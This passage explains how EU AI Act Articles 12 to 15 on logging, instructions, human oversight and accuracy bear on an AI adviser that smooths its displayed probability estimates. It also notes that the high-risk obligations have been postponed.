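Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't explicitly require a log of unsmoothed estimates, but a log of only the displayed figures could hide the faults that monitoring is meant to find.

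Article 13 requires a system's instructions to help the organisations that use it interpret its output, and to include information about its accuracy and limitations. A developer who smooths a probability should therefore explain the smoothing rule and the delays it can cause.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Showing the live estimate beside a steady recommendation would help with most of these tasks, because the overseer could see when the two diverged.

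Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both, but it doesn't require the answers themselves to be steady. A heavily smoothed adviser could perform less consistently, because its accuracy would drop after every major piece of news. The developer must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. Since users act on what they see, the declared figure should describe the displayed estimate.

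Developers have some time to prepare. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The protection against automation bias may be the weakest of these. A developer might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, but in experiments, instructions and training haven't prevented the bias. Testing whether overseers catch errors inserted on purpose would give regulators much better evidence that oversight works.
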